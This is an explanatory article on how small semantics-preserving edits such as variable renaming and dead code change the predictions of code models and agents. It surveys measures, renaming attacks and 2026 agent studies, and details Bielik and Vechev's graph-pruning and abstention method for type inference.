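# Making code models less sensitive to small input changes by refining their representations

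## Small changes to code and how sensitivity to them is measured

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a property of it, retrieves it, describes it or continues it. Programmers use code models to find defects, infer variable types and, increasingly, write and repair whole programs. A model's output can change after an edit that should not affect it, such as renaming a variable or adding a line that never runs. Researchers call such an edit a perturbation, and a model is robust to the extent that its output stays the same under perturbations. Representation refinement is one family of remedies that changes the representation the network uses in place of the raw text, so that the output depends less on irrelevant parts of the program.

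The following C function checks whether a buffer is empty:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, took a function from a collection of 27,318 C functions, each labelled as vulnerable or clean. A classifier built on CodeBERT, an early pre-trained code model, labelled the function correctly. When the researchers renamed the parameter `buffer` to `queue` in the two places where it occurs, the classifier's label flipped, although both versions do exactly the same thing. Even on the original code, the classifier labelled only 63.76% of the test functions correctly, with two possible labels.

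### From text to prediction

A network computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted in several steps. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are fragments that occur often in a large body of text. CodeBERT's tokenizer, for example, can split the name `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`. The splits depend on frequency, not grammar. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) report in *TokDrift* that the Llama-3 tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into `sorted`, `L` and `st`, but `sorted_lst` into `sorted` and `_lst`. A compiler treats each full name as a single identifier, which is a name chosen by the programmer.

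The model represents each token with a vector called its embedding, which it looks up in a large table. `buffer` and `queue` have different embeddings, so the renaming replaces the vectors at two positions in the input. The network then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other positions. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. A final step turns hidden states into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. The effect of the renaming therefore spreads from two positions to the rest of the function, and the prediction flips if a different label ends up with the highest score.

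The effect of a small edit on a model's hidden states varies by layer. Li and colleagues compared hidden states before and after an edit in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was close to 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output. For a few edits, such as adding a space between two parentheses, it stayed low in the middle layers too, and these were among the edits that changed the models' results most often. A large model therefore undoes only part of an edit's effect on its own.

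Some code models take a sequence of tokens as input, and others take a structure such as a syntax tree or a program graph. A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest. For `if (x > 0) y = false`, the top node is the `if`, its children are the comparison and the assignment, and the leaves are `x`, `0`, `y` and `false`. A program graph is a syntax tree with extra edges. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) add an edge between any two uses of the same variable and between each return statement and the declaration of its function. In `buffer_empty`, for example, an edge joins the two occurrences of `buffer`. A graph neural network computes its answer by passing messages along the edges, so the edges determine which parts of the program can influence each prediction. The word "representation" covers program graphs, token embeddings and hidden states.

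### What makes a change small

Researchers define a "small" change to code by what it preserves, usually the program's behaviour, and by how many edits they allow. In images, an attacker can fool a classifier by changing each pixel's brightness too slightly for anyone to see. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* that code has no equivalent, because a reader can see every edit.

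The input is also discrete, so no name lies halfway between `buffer` and `queue`. Searches for a harmful edit usually rely on the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to the input affects the model's loss, a measure of its error. But a token's position in a table cannot change by a tiny amount. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) instead represent a name as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at that name's place. They take the gradient with respect to this list and use it to choose the replacement name. They tested the method on code2vec, a model that predicts the name of a Java method from its body. For a method that sorts an array, code2vec predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. After the variable `array` was renamed `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with a probability of 99.97%.

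A programmer would count that as one edit, but it changed the input everywhere the variable occurred. An edit can also cause an error far from where it was made. In a C# example from the same work, a model correctly filled a blank in a method called `Equals` until the researchers renamed a local variable in a different method to `scsqbhj`. Bielik and Vechev point out that one edit can also make many predictions wrong at once. In their example, renaming the parameter `hex` to `color` causes a type-inference model to predict the wrong type for both the parameter and a function call on it.

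Most edits made without regard to a programming language's rules produce invalid code. In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) tested an attack designed for English sentences, which replaces words with others that have similar embeddings, on C and C++ code. The attack changed the classifier's answer for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of its outputs were valid code. When only valid outputs counted as successes, its success rate was 10.3%.

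Harmless edits to code fall into two kinds that should not be confused. A semantics-preserving transformation leaves the program's behaviour the same. The standard example is renaming a variable consistently, and another is adding dead code (code that has no effect). A label-preserving modification leaves the correct answer for the task the same, even if the program now behaves differently. Bielik and Vechev, whose task is type prediction, allow replacing `2` with `7` or `true` with `false` because the types stay the same. Allowing such replacements would be a mistake in vulnerability detection, where changing a `2` to a `7` may turn a safe array access into an overflow.

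Guaranteeing that a code change preserves a program's behaviour is harder than it looks. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for numbers but not for strings, and that adding a method that never runs can change the behaviour of a program that inspects its own structure. They checked their transformations against about 43,000 tests in three Python projects. No test outcome changed, which they describe as evidence, but not proof, that the transformations preserve behaviour.

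### Average case, worst case and three measures

A tester can draw perturbations at random and report the average effect, or search for the most harmful perturbation, and the two methods give very different results. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured both on seq2seq and code2seq, two models that predict the names of Java methods. On unmodified programs, seq2seq had an F1 score of 37.8 and code2seq had 41.4. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points each model lost to a single type of edit.

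| Edit | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, searched | code2seq, random | code2seq, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Insert a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap code in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Anyone who had tested only random names would have concluded that names hardly matter to these models. Random testing is the right way to estimate how ordinary editing affects a model, but it cannot show how badly the model may fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

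Most of the literature on classifiers uses three measures. Let $D$ be a test set of $N$ pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a snippet of code and $y$ its correct label. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of versions of $x$ that the tester allows, including the original. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}{N}$$

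Robust accuracy is the share that the model gets right under every perturbation:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x') = y \text{ for all } x' \in \Delta(x)\}|}{N}$$

Attack success rate leaves out the inputs that the model got wrong from the start. Among the rest, it is the share for which a search finds a perturbation that makes the prediction wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y \text{ and the search finds } x' \in \Delta(x) \text{ with } f(x') \neq y\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}|}$$

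If a model labels 88 of 100 snippets correctly and 45 of those stay correct under attack, its clean accuracy is 88%, its robust accuracy is 45%, and the attack success rate is 43/88, or about 49%. If all three figures come from the same search, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The different denominators can make a worse model look better. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy to 60%, and 42 of the 60 correct predictions survive the attack. The attack success rate has dropped from 49% to 30%, but the number of snippets the model gets right under attack has also dropped, from 45 to 42. An attack success rate therefore means little without the clean accuracy.

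Nobody can try every member of $\Delta(x)$ when it contains all possible names. In practice, "every perturbation" means every perturbation tried, so a weak search makes the model look more robust than it is. This is one of several ways a measured gain can overstate robustness.

Definitions also vary between papers. Bielik and Vechev let their model give no prediction when it is uncertain, and their "robustness" measure counts this as acceptable. Li and colleagues define sensitivity as the percentage of results that flip between right and wrong, counting only inputs that the edit changes. They introduced it because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Across nine language models, each of their renaming and spacing rules changed mean accuracy by between -2.90 and +0.32 points. Sensitivity averaged 9.26% for the renaming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules.

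### Two renaming attacks

Two search methods, MHM and ALERT, recur throughout the work on renaming. Both rely only on the model's predicted labels and its confidence in them.

MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), from Zhang and colleagues, repeatedly picks a variable and a new name for it at random. It keeps the change with a probability that depends on how much the change lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. All of its outputs were valid code, and it succeeded against 71.3% of correctly classified programs for one classifier and 92.1% for another. The second classifier was more accurate on clean inputs (98.2% versus 92.9%).

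ALERT, from Yang and colleagues, uses a pre-trained model to generate variable names that suit the context. It tries them on the most influential variables first and, if that fails, uses a genetic algorithm (a search that recombines its best attempts). It aims for renamings that a human reviewer would accept. In the `buffer_empty` example, MHM succeeded with the name `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT succeeded with `queue`.

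Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same natural-looking names to choose from as ALERT, so that the comparison between the two searches would be fair. Against the same CodeBERT vulnerability classifier, MHM succeeded on 35.66% of inputs and ALERT on 53.62%. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the search, and two rates are comparable only if the search was the same.

### How sensitive current systems are

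CodeBERT and its contemporaries have given way mostly to code agents, which are large language models that work in a loop, searching a repository, editing files and running tests. A surrounding program, called a scaffold or harness, passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Three studies from 2026 measured how rewriting a repository without changing its behaviour affects these agents.

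Mahmud and colleagues used 54 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. They combined two scaffolds with four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5), for 16 configurations across the two collections. Their generator randomly picks three of 14 transformations and applies each at 70% of the eligible places in the files it selects. For each issue, every agent ran 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. The repeated runs on the original are necessary because an agent that solves a task once may fail on a second attempt even if the task is unchanged.

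The share of solved issues fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, significantly so in six. The average drop across all 16 was about two percentage points. The largest, 6.7 points, was for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for roughly two-thirds of it. No model was consistently the most robust. Qwen lost 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 5.2 with the other. Costs changed more than success rates, by up to 23.0%. The generator didn't search for the most damaging rewrites, so these figures reflect average damage, and a deliberate attacker could do more.

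Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found larger drops with a more thorough rewrite. They reworded the issue, reordered definitions, rewrote the code near the fault, and renamed everything the repository defines, including its files and modules. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The researchers tested each step separately on three of the models, and renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables, which may explain much of the difference.

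Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the models having memorised the original names in these popular repositories during training. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of 110 issues newer than the model, both before and after they rewrote them. The explanation is plausible, but 17.27% of 110 is only 19 issues. A decline proportional to the one on the older benchmark would have meant four or five fewer solved issues, a difference small enough to arise by chance.

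The steepest declines come from security work. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a C or C++ codebase with a known vulnerability and asked for an input that would trigger it. They collected recurring edits from real commit histories, such as moving repeated statements into a shared helper function, and applied 21 of them. Across nine combinations of model and harness, these natural edits lowered the mean success rate from 32.8% to 19.1%, while six traditional synthetic edits, including renaming, lowered it to 26.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex harness fell from 63.3% to 36.8% under the natural edits. Renaming identifiers was unusually harmful for a synthetic edit and lowered the same agent's success rate to 30.0%.

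The researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved within 20 minutes, so the success rates are weak evidence about vulnerabilities in general. Most of the reported rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 runs per condition, so a single run would change a rate by more than three percentage points. Some edits raised the success rate in three of the nine combinations, but the overall direction is clear because each category of natural edit lowered the average significantly. The agents also had less information than in the repair studies, where the issue text describes what is wrong. Here they had only the code, which would make its wording and layout matter more.

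### Two routes to lower sensitivity

One remedy is to train the predictor on perturbed inputs. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training uses the worst allowed version of each example instead:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to withstand it. For code, the attack takes the most computation. A function with three parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 names has about a trillion possible renamings, and training would have to search them repeatedly for every example. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this computation by preparing the edited programs in advance with the new names left blank, so that training only had to fill in the blanks. They also trained against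 one edit at a time and found that the resulting models withstood sequences of several edits as well.

The other remedy is to change what the representation carries. The crudest version replaces every variable name with the same "unknown" symbol, and Yefet and colleagues included it among their defences. No renaming can then alter the prediction, but the model also loses the information in the names, and good names carry a lot of it. The agents in the security study could do something similar by rewriting the code before analysing it. When Zhu and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol do this and told it which edit they had applied, it regained 25.9 points on average against the synthetic edits but only 3.5 against the natural ones.

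A more selective method keeps only the information that a particular prediction needs, as Bielik and Vechev do by deleting edges from the program graph. This can be combined with adversarial training, because when a model depends on fewer parts of the program, the inner search has fewer places where a change could affect the prediction.

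## Removing the parts of a program that a prediction does not need

The task of working out what kind of value each expression in a program holds, such as a number or a string, is called type inference. Bielik and Vechev chose this task for the method that introduced learned representation refinement to code. Their running example is a short JavaScript function that extracts a colour from its text form:

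```js
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

The model makes a separate prediction at each of twelve positions. At `parseInt`, for example, the right answer is "number", because `parseInt` turns text into a number. A programmer can tell this from the function's name alone, but most neural models of code at the time computed every prediction from the whole program, which could be hundreds of lines long.

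Bielik and Vechev argue that adversarial training works poorly on code when predictions depend on the whole program, because an edit anywhere can then affect them. The number of possible edits is unlimited, since more dead code can always be added, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. In their experiments, adversarial training alone improved robustness slightly or not at all.

Their solution is to prune the program first and run adversarial training on what is left. If a prediction depends on only one of a function's three parameters, for example, the number of renamings to search falls from about a trillion to 10,000, one for each name in the vocabulary, and a computer can try them all. In the lecture slides *Robust Models for Source Code*, Bielik (2020) expresses this as a change to the inner search of adversarial training. With $\alpha(x)$ for the pruned version of the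 program $x$, the objective becomes:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \Delta(\alpha(x))} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

After pruning, the search covers only edits to the part of the program that can still affect the prediction. This helps with every kind of edit, including adding or removing statements, whereas a gradient can guide only the replacement of single words. For predicting the type of `parseInt`, the slides show the pruned program as `parseInt(_, _)`, a call with that name and two arguments of any kind.

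### A rule for keeping edges

The method works on the program graph, which has three types of edges: syntax tree, same variable and return. Each node has a type, such as "identifier" or "binary expression", and a value, such as `hex` or `>>`. Messages can initially travel both ways along every edge, but pruning can delete one direction and keep the other, so the two directions count as separate edges below.

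A refinement deletes edges and leaves the nodes in place. It sorts edges by their edge feature, which consists of the edge's type and the types of the two nodes it connects. For an edge from node $s$ to node $t$:

$$\phi(s,t) = (\text{type of the edge},\ \text{type of } s,\ \text{type of } t)$$

In `v >> 16`, for example, the edge from `16` to the operation above it has the feature (syntax tree, number literal, binary expression). Let $\Phi$ be the set of all edge features in the training programs. A refinement $\alpha$ is a subset of $\Phi$, and it keeps exactly the edges whose features are in that subset:

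$$E' = \{(s,t) \in E : \phi(s,t) \in \alpha\}$$

The aim is to keep as few edges as possible while the model $f$ performs about as well as before. Writing $|\alpha(x)|$ for the number of edges left in program $x$, the objective is:

$$\min_{\alpha \subseteq \Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} |\alpha(x)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x,y)} L(f(x), y) \approx \sum_{(x,y)} L(f(\alpha(x)), y)$$

Without the constraint, deleting every edge would be the best solution. Both sums include every training example, even those the model gets wrong.

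The rule uses only an edge and its two ends to decide whether to keep that edge, and this restriction is essential. If a second neural network read the whole program to decide which edges to keep, renaming a variable hundreds of lines away could change its decision, which would change the graph and then the prediction. The prediction would still depend on the whole program, but through the pruning step instead of the predictor.

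A local rule also cannot distinguish between edges that have the same feature. In a call `f(a, b)`, both arguments are identifiers in the same kind of place, so a refinement must keep the edges from both or from neither. If it keeps the edges from number literals to binary expressions, it keeps them all in every program. Bielik and Vechev left node values out of the edge feature as regularisation, simplifying the rule so that it would fit new programs better. As a result, the rule cannot use variable names.

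### Choosing the edges with a flow problem

Trying every refinement is impossible. A set of 100 edge features has about $10^{30}$ subsets, and measuring the loss for each would require a pass over the training data. Bielik and Vechev therefore replace the objective with a network flow problem, which standard software can solve.

They start by measuring how much each node matters to a prediction. For each node $v$, they take the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's embedding $e_v$, add up the absolute values of its entries, and scale the results so that they sum to 1 over the program:

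$$g_v = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_v} L(f(x), y) \right\rVert_1, \qquad a_v = \frac{g_v}{\sum_u g_u}$$

The number $a_v$ is the node's attribution. A node with an attribution of 0.7 accounts for 70% of the loss's total sensitivity to small changes in the embeddings.

The method then converts attribution into flow. The node where the model makes its prediction is the sink, which absorbs all the flow. Every other node $v$ whose attribution $a_v$ exceeds a chosen threshold is a source and sends out $100 \cdot a_v$ units, rounded down to a whole number, so an attribution below 0.01 produces no flow whatever the threshold. The method ignores the sink's own attribution because a node needs no edge to reach itself.

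The flow has to travel along edges, and the edges need capacity. Let $f_{st}$ be the flow from $s$ to $t$, and let $c_q$ be the capacity of every edge with feature $q$. Let $r_v$ be the number of units that node $v$ produces, which is negative for the sink and zero for nodes that are neither source nor sink. The solver then finds whole numbers that satisfy:

$$\min \sum_{q \in \Phi} c_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le f_{st} \le c_{\phi(s,t)} \quad \text{and} \quad r_v + \sum_{s} f_{sv} = \sum_{t} f_{vt}$$

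The first constraint keeps the flow on each edge within its capacity. The second requires that whatever a node produces or receives also leaves it. This is an integer linear program because the objective and constraints are linear and the unknowns are whole numbers. Bielik and Vechev's published code solves it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The refinement consists of every feature that ends up with a capacity above zero.

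In the worked example, the model makes a prediction at node 1 of a small tree. Nodes 1 and 2 have type A, nodes 3 and 5 have type B, and node 6 has type D. Node 1 has an attribution of 0.3 and node 6 has 0.7, so node 6 is the only source and sends 70 units to node 1 along the only route, which goes through node 3. The table gives the solution for the relevant edges.

| Edge | Feature | Capacity | Flow |
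|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 3 | (tree, D, B) | 70 | 70 |
| 3 to 1 | (tree, B, A) | 70 | 70 |
| 5 to 2 | (tree, B, A) | 70 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | (tree, A, A) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | (tree, A, B) | 0 | 0 |

The solver selects two features, at a total cost of 140, and the refinement keeps both. It also keeps the edge from node 5 to node 2, which carries no flow, because that edge has the same feature as the one from node 3 to node 1. The extra edge does no harm in this graph because the edge from node 2 to node 1 is gone, so a message from node 5 stops at node 2. In a larger program, an unneeded edge like this could complete a path to the prediction.

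The full problem includes all the training examples. Each example has its own flow, but they all share the same capacities. If a second example needs to send 50 units along an edge of type (tree, B, A), the 70 units of capacity already allocated are enough. If it needs 80, the solver's objective rises by only 10. The solver therefore tends to select a small set of features that serves many examples.

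The flow problem only approximates the original objective. It adds up capacities per feature, so a feature that occurs 10,000 times in the training programs adds no more to the total than one that occurs once, if both carry the same flow. It also replaces the requirement that the loss stay roughly the same with the requirement that every important node keep a path to the prediction, so a network that learned from the full graph may still perform worse on the pruned one. Attribution is also a rough guide, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a renaming is a large one. Further training on the pruned graph can recover some of the lost performance.

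### Letting the model abstain

Some types are impossible to infer from the available code. If a function only passes a parameter to a library outside the model's input, the parameter could have any type. A model that must still predict a type will use weak clues from all over the file, so preserving its accuracy would require keeping most of the edges. Bielik and Vechev therefore let the model abstain, using a method from Liu and colleagues (2019).

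The network gets one extra label, "abstain", and a different loss. Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $i$. The new loss also gives credit for the probability on "abstain":

$$L = -\log\left(o \cdot p_i + p_{\text{abstain}}\right)$$

The weight $o$ sets how much a correct answer is worth compared with abstaining. A model that cannot determine whether a variable is a string or a number can give each label a probability of 0.5, or it can put all its probability on "abstain". The table compares the loss in these two cases with the loss for a confident correct answer. Lower is better, and the loss can be negative because $o$ can exceed 1.

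| Weight $o$ | Even guess between two labels | Abstain | Confident and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | -1.50 | 0 | -2.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | -0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing is better than abstaining at a weight of 9, equally good at 2, and worse at 1. Training starts with the weight $o$ equal to the number of labels, which is nine in the type-inference task: four basic types, four kinds of function that return them, and a label for everything else. At that weight, even a blind guess spread over all nine labels has a loss of 0, so abstaining offers no advantage. Training then lowers the weight to 1 in small steps.

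The weight must start high because at a weight of 1 the loss is $-\log(1 - w)$, where $w$ is the total probability on wrong labels, so a model that always abstains has a loss of zero. By the time the weight falls to 1, the model already predicts the easier examples correctly, and the loss pushes only the doubtful ones towards "abstain". If the user accepts less than 100% accuracy on the training examples, the weight stops slightly above 1.

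After training, the user sets a threshold $h$, and the model makes a prediction only if its certainty, $1 - p_{\text{abstain}}$, is at least $h$. If it assigns 0.54 to "number", 0.06 to "string" and 0.40 to "abstain", its certainty is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts "number", and the probability of that label, rescaled to exclude "abstain", is 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, it abstains. In Bielik and Vechev's illustration, a threshold of 0.9 leaves five of the twelve predictions in the colour function: the first `v`, `parseInt`, `substring` and the two number literals.

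Bielik and Vechev rejected the simpler option of ignoring low-probability predictions because neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong predictions, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Training the "abstain" label together with the others can reduce errors to zero on the training examples, though not on new programs.

Abstention also makes robustness easier, since the model only has to either answer correctly or abstain on every version of a program. A model that always abstained would therefore count as perfectly robust, even though it would be useless.

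### Training one model, then a chain of models

The method combines abstention, pruning and adversarial training in a loop. The user chooses a target accuracy for the predictions that the model does make, normally 100%. Training a single model then takes the following steps:

1. Train the model with the abstention loss on unmodified programs, aiming slightly below the target accuracy. This gives a quick estimate of which examples the model can predict with confidence.
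2. Compute the attributions and solve the flow problem. If the new refinement is no smaller than the last one, leave the loop.
3. Delete the edges outside the refinement from all the training graphs.
4. Run adversarial training on the pruned graphs, starting from the current model, and return to step 2.

After the loop, the threshold $h$ is set to the value that gives the target accuracy. Pruning and adversarial training can make each other more effective. Pruning narrows the search for harmful edits, and adversarial training discourages reliance on features that an edit can easily change. Those features then get lower attributions, so the next refinement may be able to drop their edges.

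The search for harmful edits in step 4 is random. For each example, it draws a probability and applies an allowed edit with that probability at each place that still has a path to the prediction. It tries 20 modifications per example and draws new ones in every pass over the data. Renaming variables or replacing constants once throughout the training set takes 0.1 seconds, because the search can change the numbers in the network's input directly. Adding or removing code takes about 7 seconds, because the search has to turn that input back into source code, edit it and convert it again.

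A single model trained this way makes predictions only for examples where its confidence is high, so Bielik and Vechev train several models in sequence. After training each one, they add its predictions to the programs as annotations, remove the examples it made predictions for, and train the next model on the rest. They stop when a new model abstains on every remaining example.

In the colour function, the first model might predict that `parseInt` returns a number. The second model receives that annotation as input and can learn that the left side of an assignment has the same type as the right side. It can then infer the type of `v` without having learned anything about `parseInt`. Bielik and Vechev compare this to a static analyser, a program that infers facts about code by applying rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts.

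The chain also compensates for how coarse a single refinement is, because each model has its own refinement. The return type of `parseInt` does not depend on the arguments, so a model that predicts it can ignore them, but a model that predicts the type of the second argument has to see that argument. If one model predicted both, it would either lose accuracy on the argument's type or keep edges that make it less robust when predicting the return type.

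The models must be trained one after another, so ten models take about ten times as long as one. The published code includes a command that trains a chain of eight, with a last model that covers all the remaining examples. Such a chain always gives an answer, but the last model answers for the positions where all the earlier models abstained. Errors can also spread along the chain. During training, the annotations are correct because they come from the known labels. On a new program, they are predictions, and a wrong one becomes part of the input to every later model.

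### What the pruned graph guarantees

Adversarial training provides no proof of robustness, because it only tries a sample of edits. Pruning does provide one, for some edits. In a graph neural network, each layer computes a node's new vector from its old vector and those of the nodes with an edge to it:

$$h_v^{(k+1)} = U\left(h_v^{(k)}, \{h_u^{(k)} : (u,v) \in E'\}\right)$$

After one layer, a node's vector depends on the node itself and its direct neighbours. After two layers, it also depends on the neighbours of those neighbours. However many layers there are, it can depend only on nodes with a path to it along the kept edges. If a node has no path to the predicted node, changing its value does not change the prediction. In the worked example, only nodes 3 and 6 have a path to node 1, so changing the values at nodes 2 and 5 cannot affect the prediction at node 1.

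This holds no matter how the refinement was chosen. A poor choice of edges would lower accuracy, but the disconnected nodes would still have no influence on the prediction. It does require that information travel only along edges. For example, a layer that averaged over all the nodes in the program would give every node a path to every prediction. Bielik and Vechev note that their method does not support recurrent networks, which read a program one token at a time. It also does not carry over directly to models such as CodeBERT, because their layers let every token influence every other.

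Consistently renaming a variable changes the values of some nodes but not their types, and its occurrences still refer to the same variable. Every edge therefore keeps its feature, so the refinement keeps the same edges as before the renaming. If none of the renamed occurrences has a path to the prediction, the prediction cannot change. For example, when the pruned program is `parseInt(_, _)`, renaming `hex` or `radix` cannot affect the predicted type of `parseInt`.

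If a renamed variable does have a path to the prediction, the guarantee no longer applies, but it may be possible to check every case. A model has a finite vocabulary, so it can distinguish only finitely many names. Bielik and Vechev point out that some pruned programs are small enough that every valid renaming can be tested. For larger programs, they mention techniques that calculate bounds on the output for all renamings at once, but they say applying these to realistic networks is an open problem.

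In a chain of models, a prediction can also depend on the outputs of earlier models. Suppose the second model predicts the type of `v` from the annotation on `parseInt`. The first model produced that annotation, so every node with a path to `parseInt` in the first model's graph can affect the predicted type of `v`. The first model's decision to abstain on `v` also matters, because the second model is used for `v` only if the first abstains. The guarantee therefore covers only nodes that cannot influence the prediction through any model up to the one that answers.

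Inserting a statement can break the guarantee, because it adds nodes and edges. The refinement applies the same rule to new edges as to old ones. Suppose an edit adds a second node of type D below node 3 in the worked example. Its edge to node 3 has the feature (tree, D, B), which the refinement keeps, so the new node has a path to node 1 and can change the prediction.

The same can happen in the colour function. Suppose someone adds this line just before the last statement:

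```js
if (false) { log(v + ""); }
```

The line never runs, and `v` is still a number. But the new occurrence of `v` has edges to the old ones because they refer to the same variable. If the refinement keeps those edges, along with the tree edges that lead from the empty string to the new `v`, the string can influence the predicted type of `v`.

An edit can also remove a path. If a new node of some other type comes between nodes 6 and 3, two edges with different features replace the old edge. Unless the refinement keeps both features, node 6 loses its connection to node 1, and the prediction loses its most important input. Wrapping code in a new block can have this effect in a real program.

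A tester can check any particular insertion by building the new graph and seeing whether anything with a path to the prediction has changed. If nothing has, the prediction is the same. Testers can't check every possible insertion in advance because there are infinitely many, so the method relies on adversarial training for the rest.

Evidence from other kinds of graph also suggests that using a small graph is not enough to make a model resist structural changes. *Sparse but Strong* (Dutta Chowdhury, Ni and colleagues, 2023) studied graph lottery tickets, which combine a pruned graph with a pruned network to make predictions faster. These models' accuracy fell sharply when an attacker changed the structure of the graph. The graphs did not represent programs and were pruned to save computation, so the result does not measure Bielik and Vechev's method, but it shows that deleting edges can leave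 a model vulnerable to the edits that the reachability guarantee does not cover.

### Other ways to choose the edges

The flow problem requires an external solver, which runs outside the network's own training. In *Improving Robustness for Models of Code via Sparse Graph Neural Networks*, Abstreiter, Bielik and Vechev (2020) proposed an alternative that needs no solver. It learns the sparse graph end to end, so the network learns to choose edges and make predictions in the same training process.

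The difficulty with end-to-end training is that an edge is either kept or deleted, and a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient. A common solution is to give each edge a gate, a number $z_{st}$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the messages along it. Training then minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every open gate:

$$\min \; L(f(x, z), y) + \lambda \sum_{(s,t) \in E} z_{st}$$

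Such a design can measure the gates' effect on the loss directly, whereas the flow problem has to estimate it from attributions. But the reachability guarantee holds only if the closed gates are exactly 0. A gate of 0.01 still lets part of a message through, so a large change at the other end might flip a prediction. Like the edge rule, the gates must also depend only on local information. If a gate depended on a variable's name, renaming the variable could open it.

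Similar methods exist outside the study of code. In *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Neural Sparsification*, Zheng, Zong and colleagues (2020) trained a network to remove graph edges that are irrelevant to the task. They were concerned that irrelevant information from neighbouring nodes makes a model less accurate on new data, which is a different problem from a deliberate attack.

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) scores each edge by its resilience to perturbations and uses the scores to prune the graph. It responds to earlier defences that sometimes damaged useful structure while trying to remove harmful edges. The tests used standard benchmark graphs such as Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. An attacker might add a false link to a citation network, and a defence can look for it. But every edge in a program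 graph follows from the code itself, including the edges of inserted dead code, so there may be no false edge to find.

Researchers can also design a sparse graph by hand. LambdaNet, a type-inference model that Wei and colleagues published in 2020, uses a static analysis to extract only the relations between types and predicts types from those. Bielik and Vechev expected LambdaNet to be quite robust for this reason. Building such an analysis takes expert knowledge of the language and the task, whereas a learned refinement needs only a program graph and labelled examples.

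## How much robustness the pruning method bought

Bielik and Vechev's full method raised the robust accuracy of one graph network from 52.1% to 67.0% without lowering its clean accuracy. This gain came from pruning, abstention, adversarial training and the chain of models combined, so it is hard to tell how much pruning contributed.

### The type-inference experiment

Bielik and Vechev chose type inference partly because a code editor would query such a model after every change the programmer makes. They collected JavaScript and TypeScript files from popular GitHub projects, and dropped near-duplicates and any file with fewer than 100 or more than 3,000 tokens. They used 3,000 of the remaining programs, split equally among training, validation (checking the model during development) and testing. Each project appeared in only one part, so a model could not score well by memorizing patterns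 specific to a project. The TypeScript compiler supplied the correct types.

Every expression counts as a separate prediction. For `x + y`, the model predicts the types of `x`, `y` and the sum, so the 1,000 test programs contain 121,153 predictions. The log of the main run, which Bielik and Vechev published with their code, covers 25,120 predictions, about a fifth of that number.

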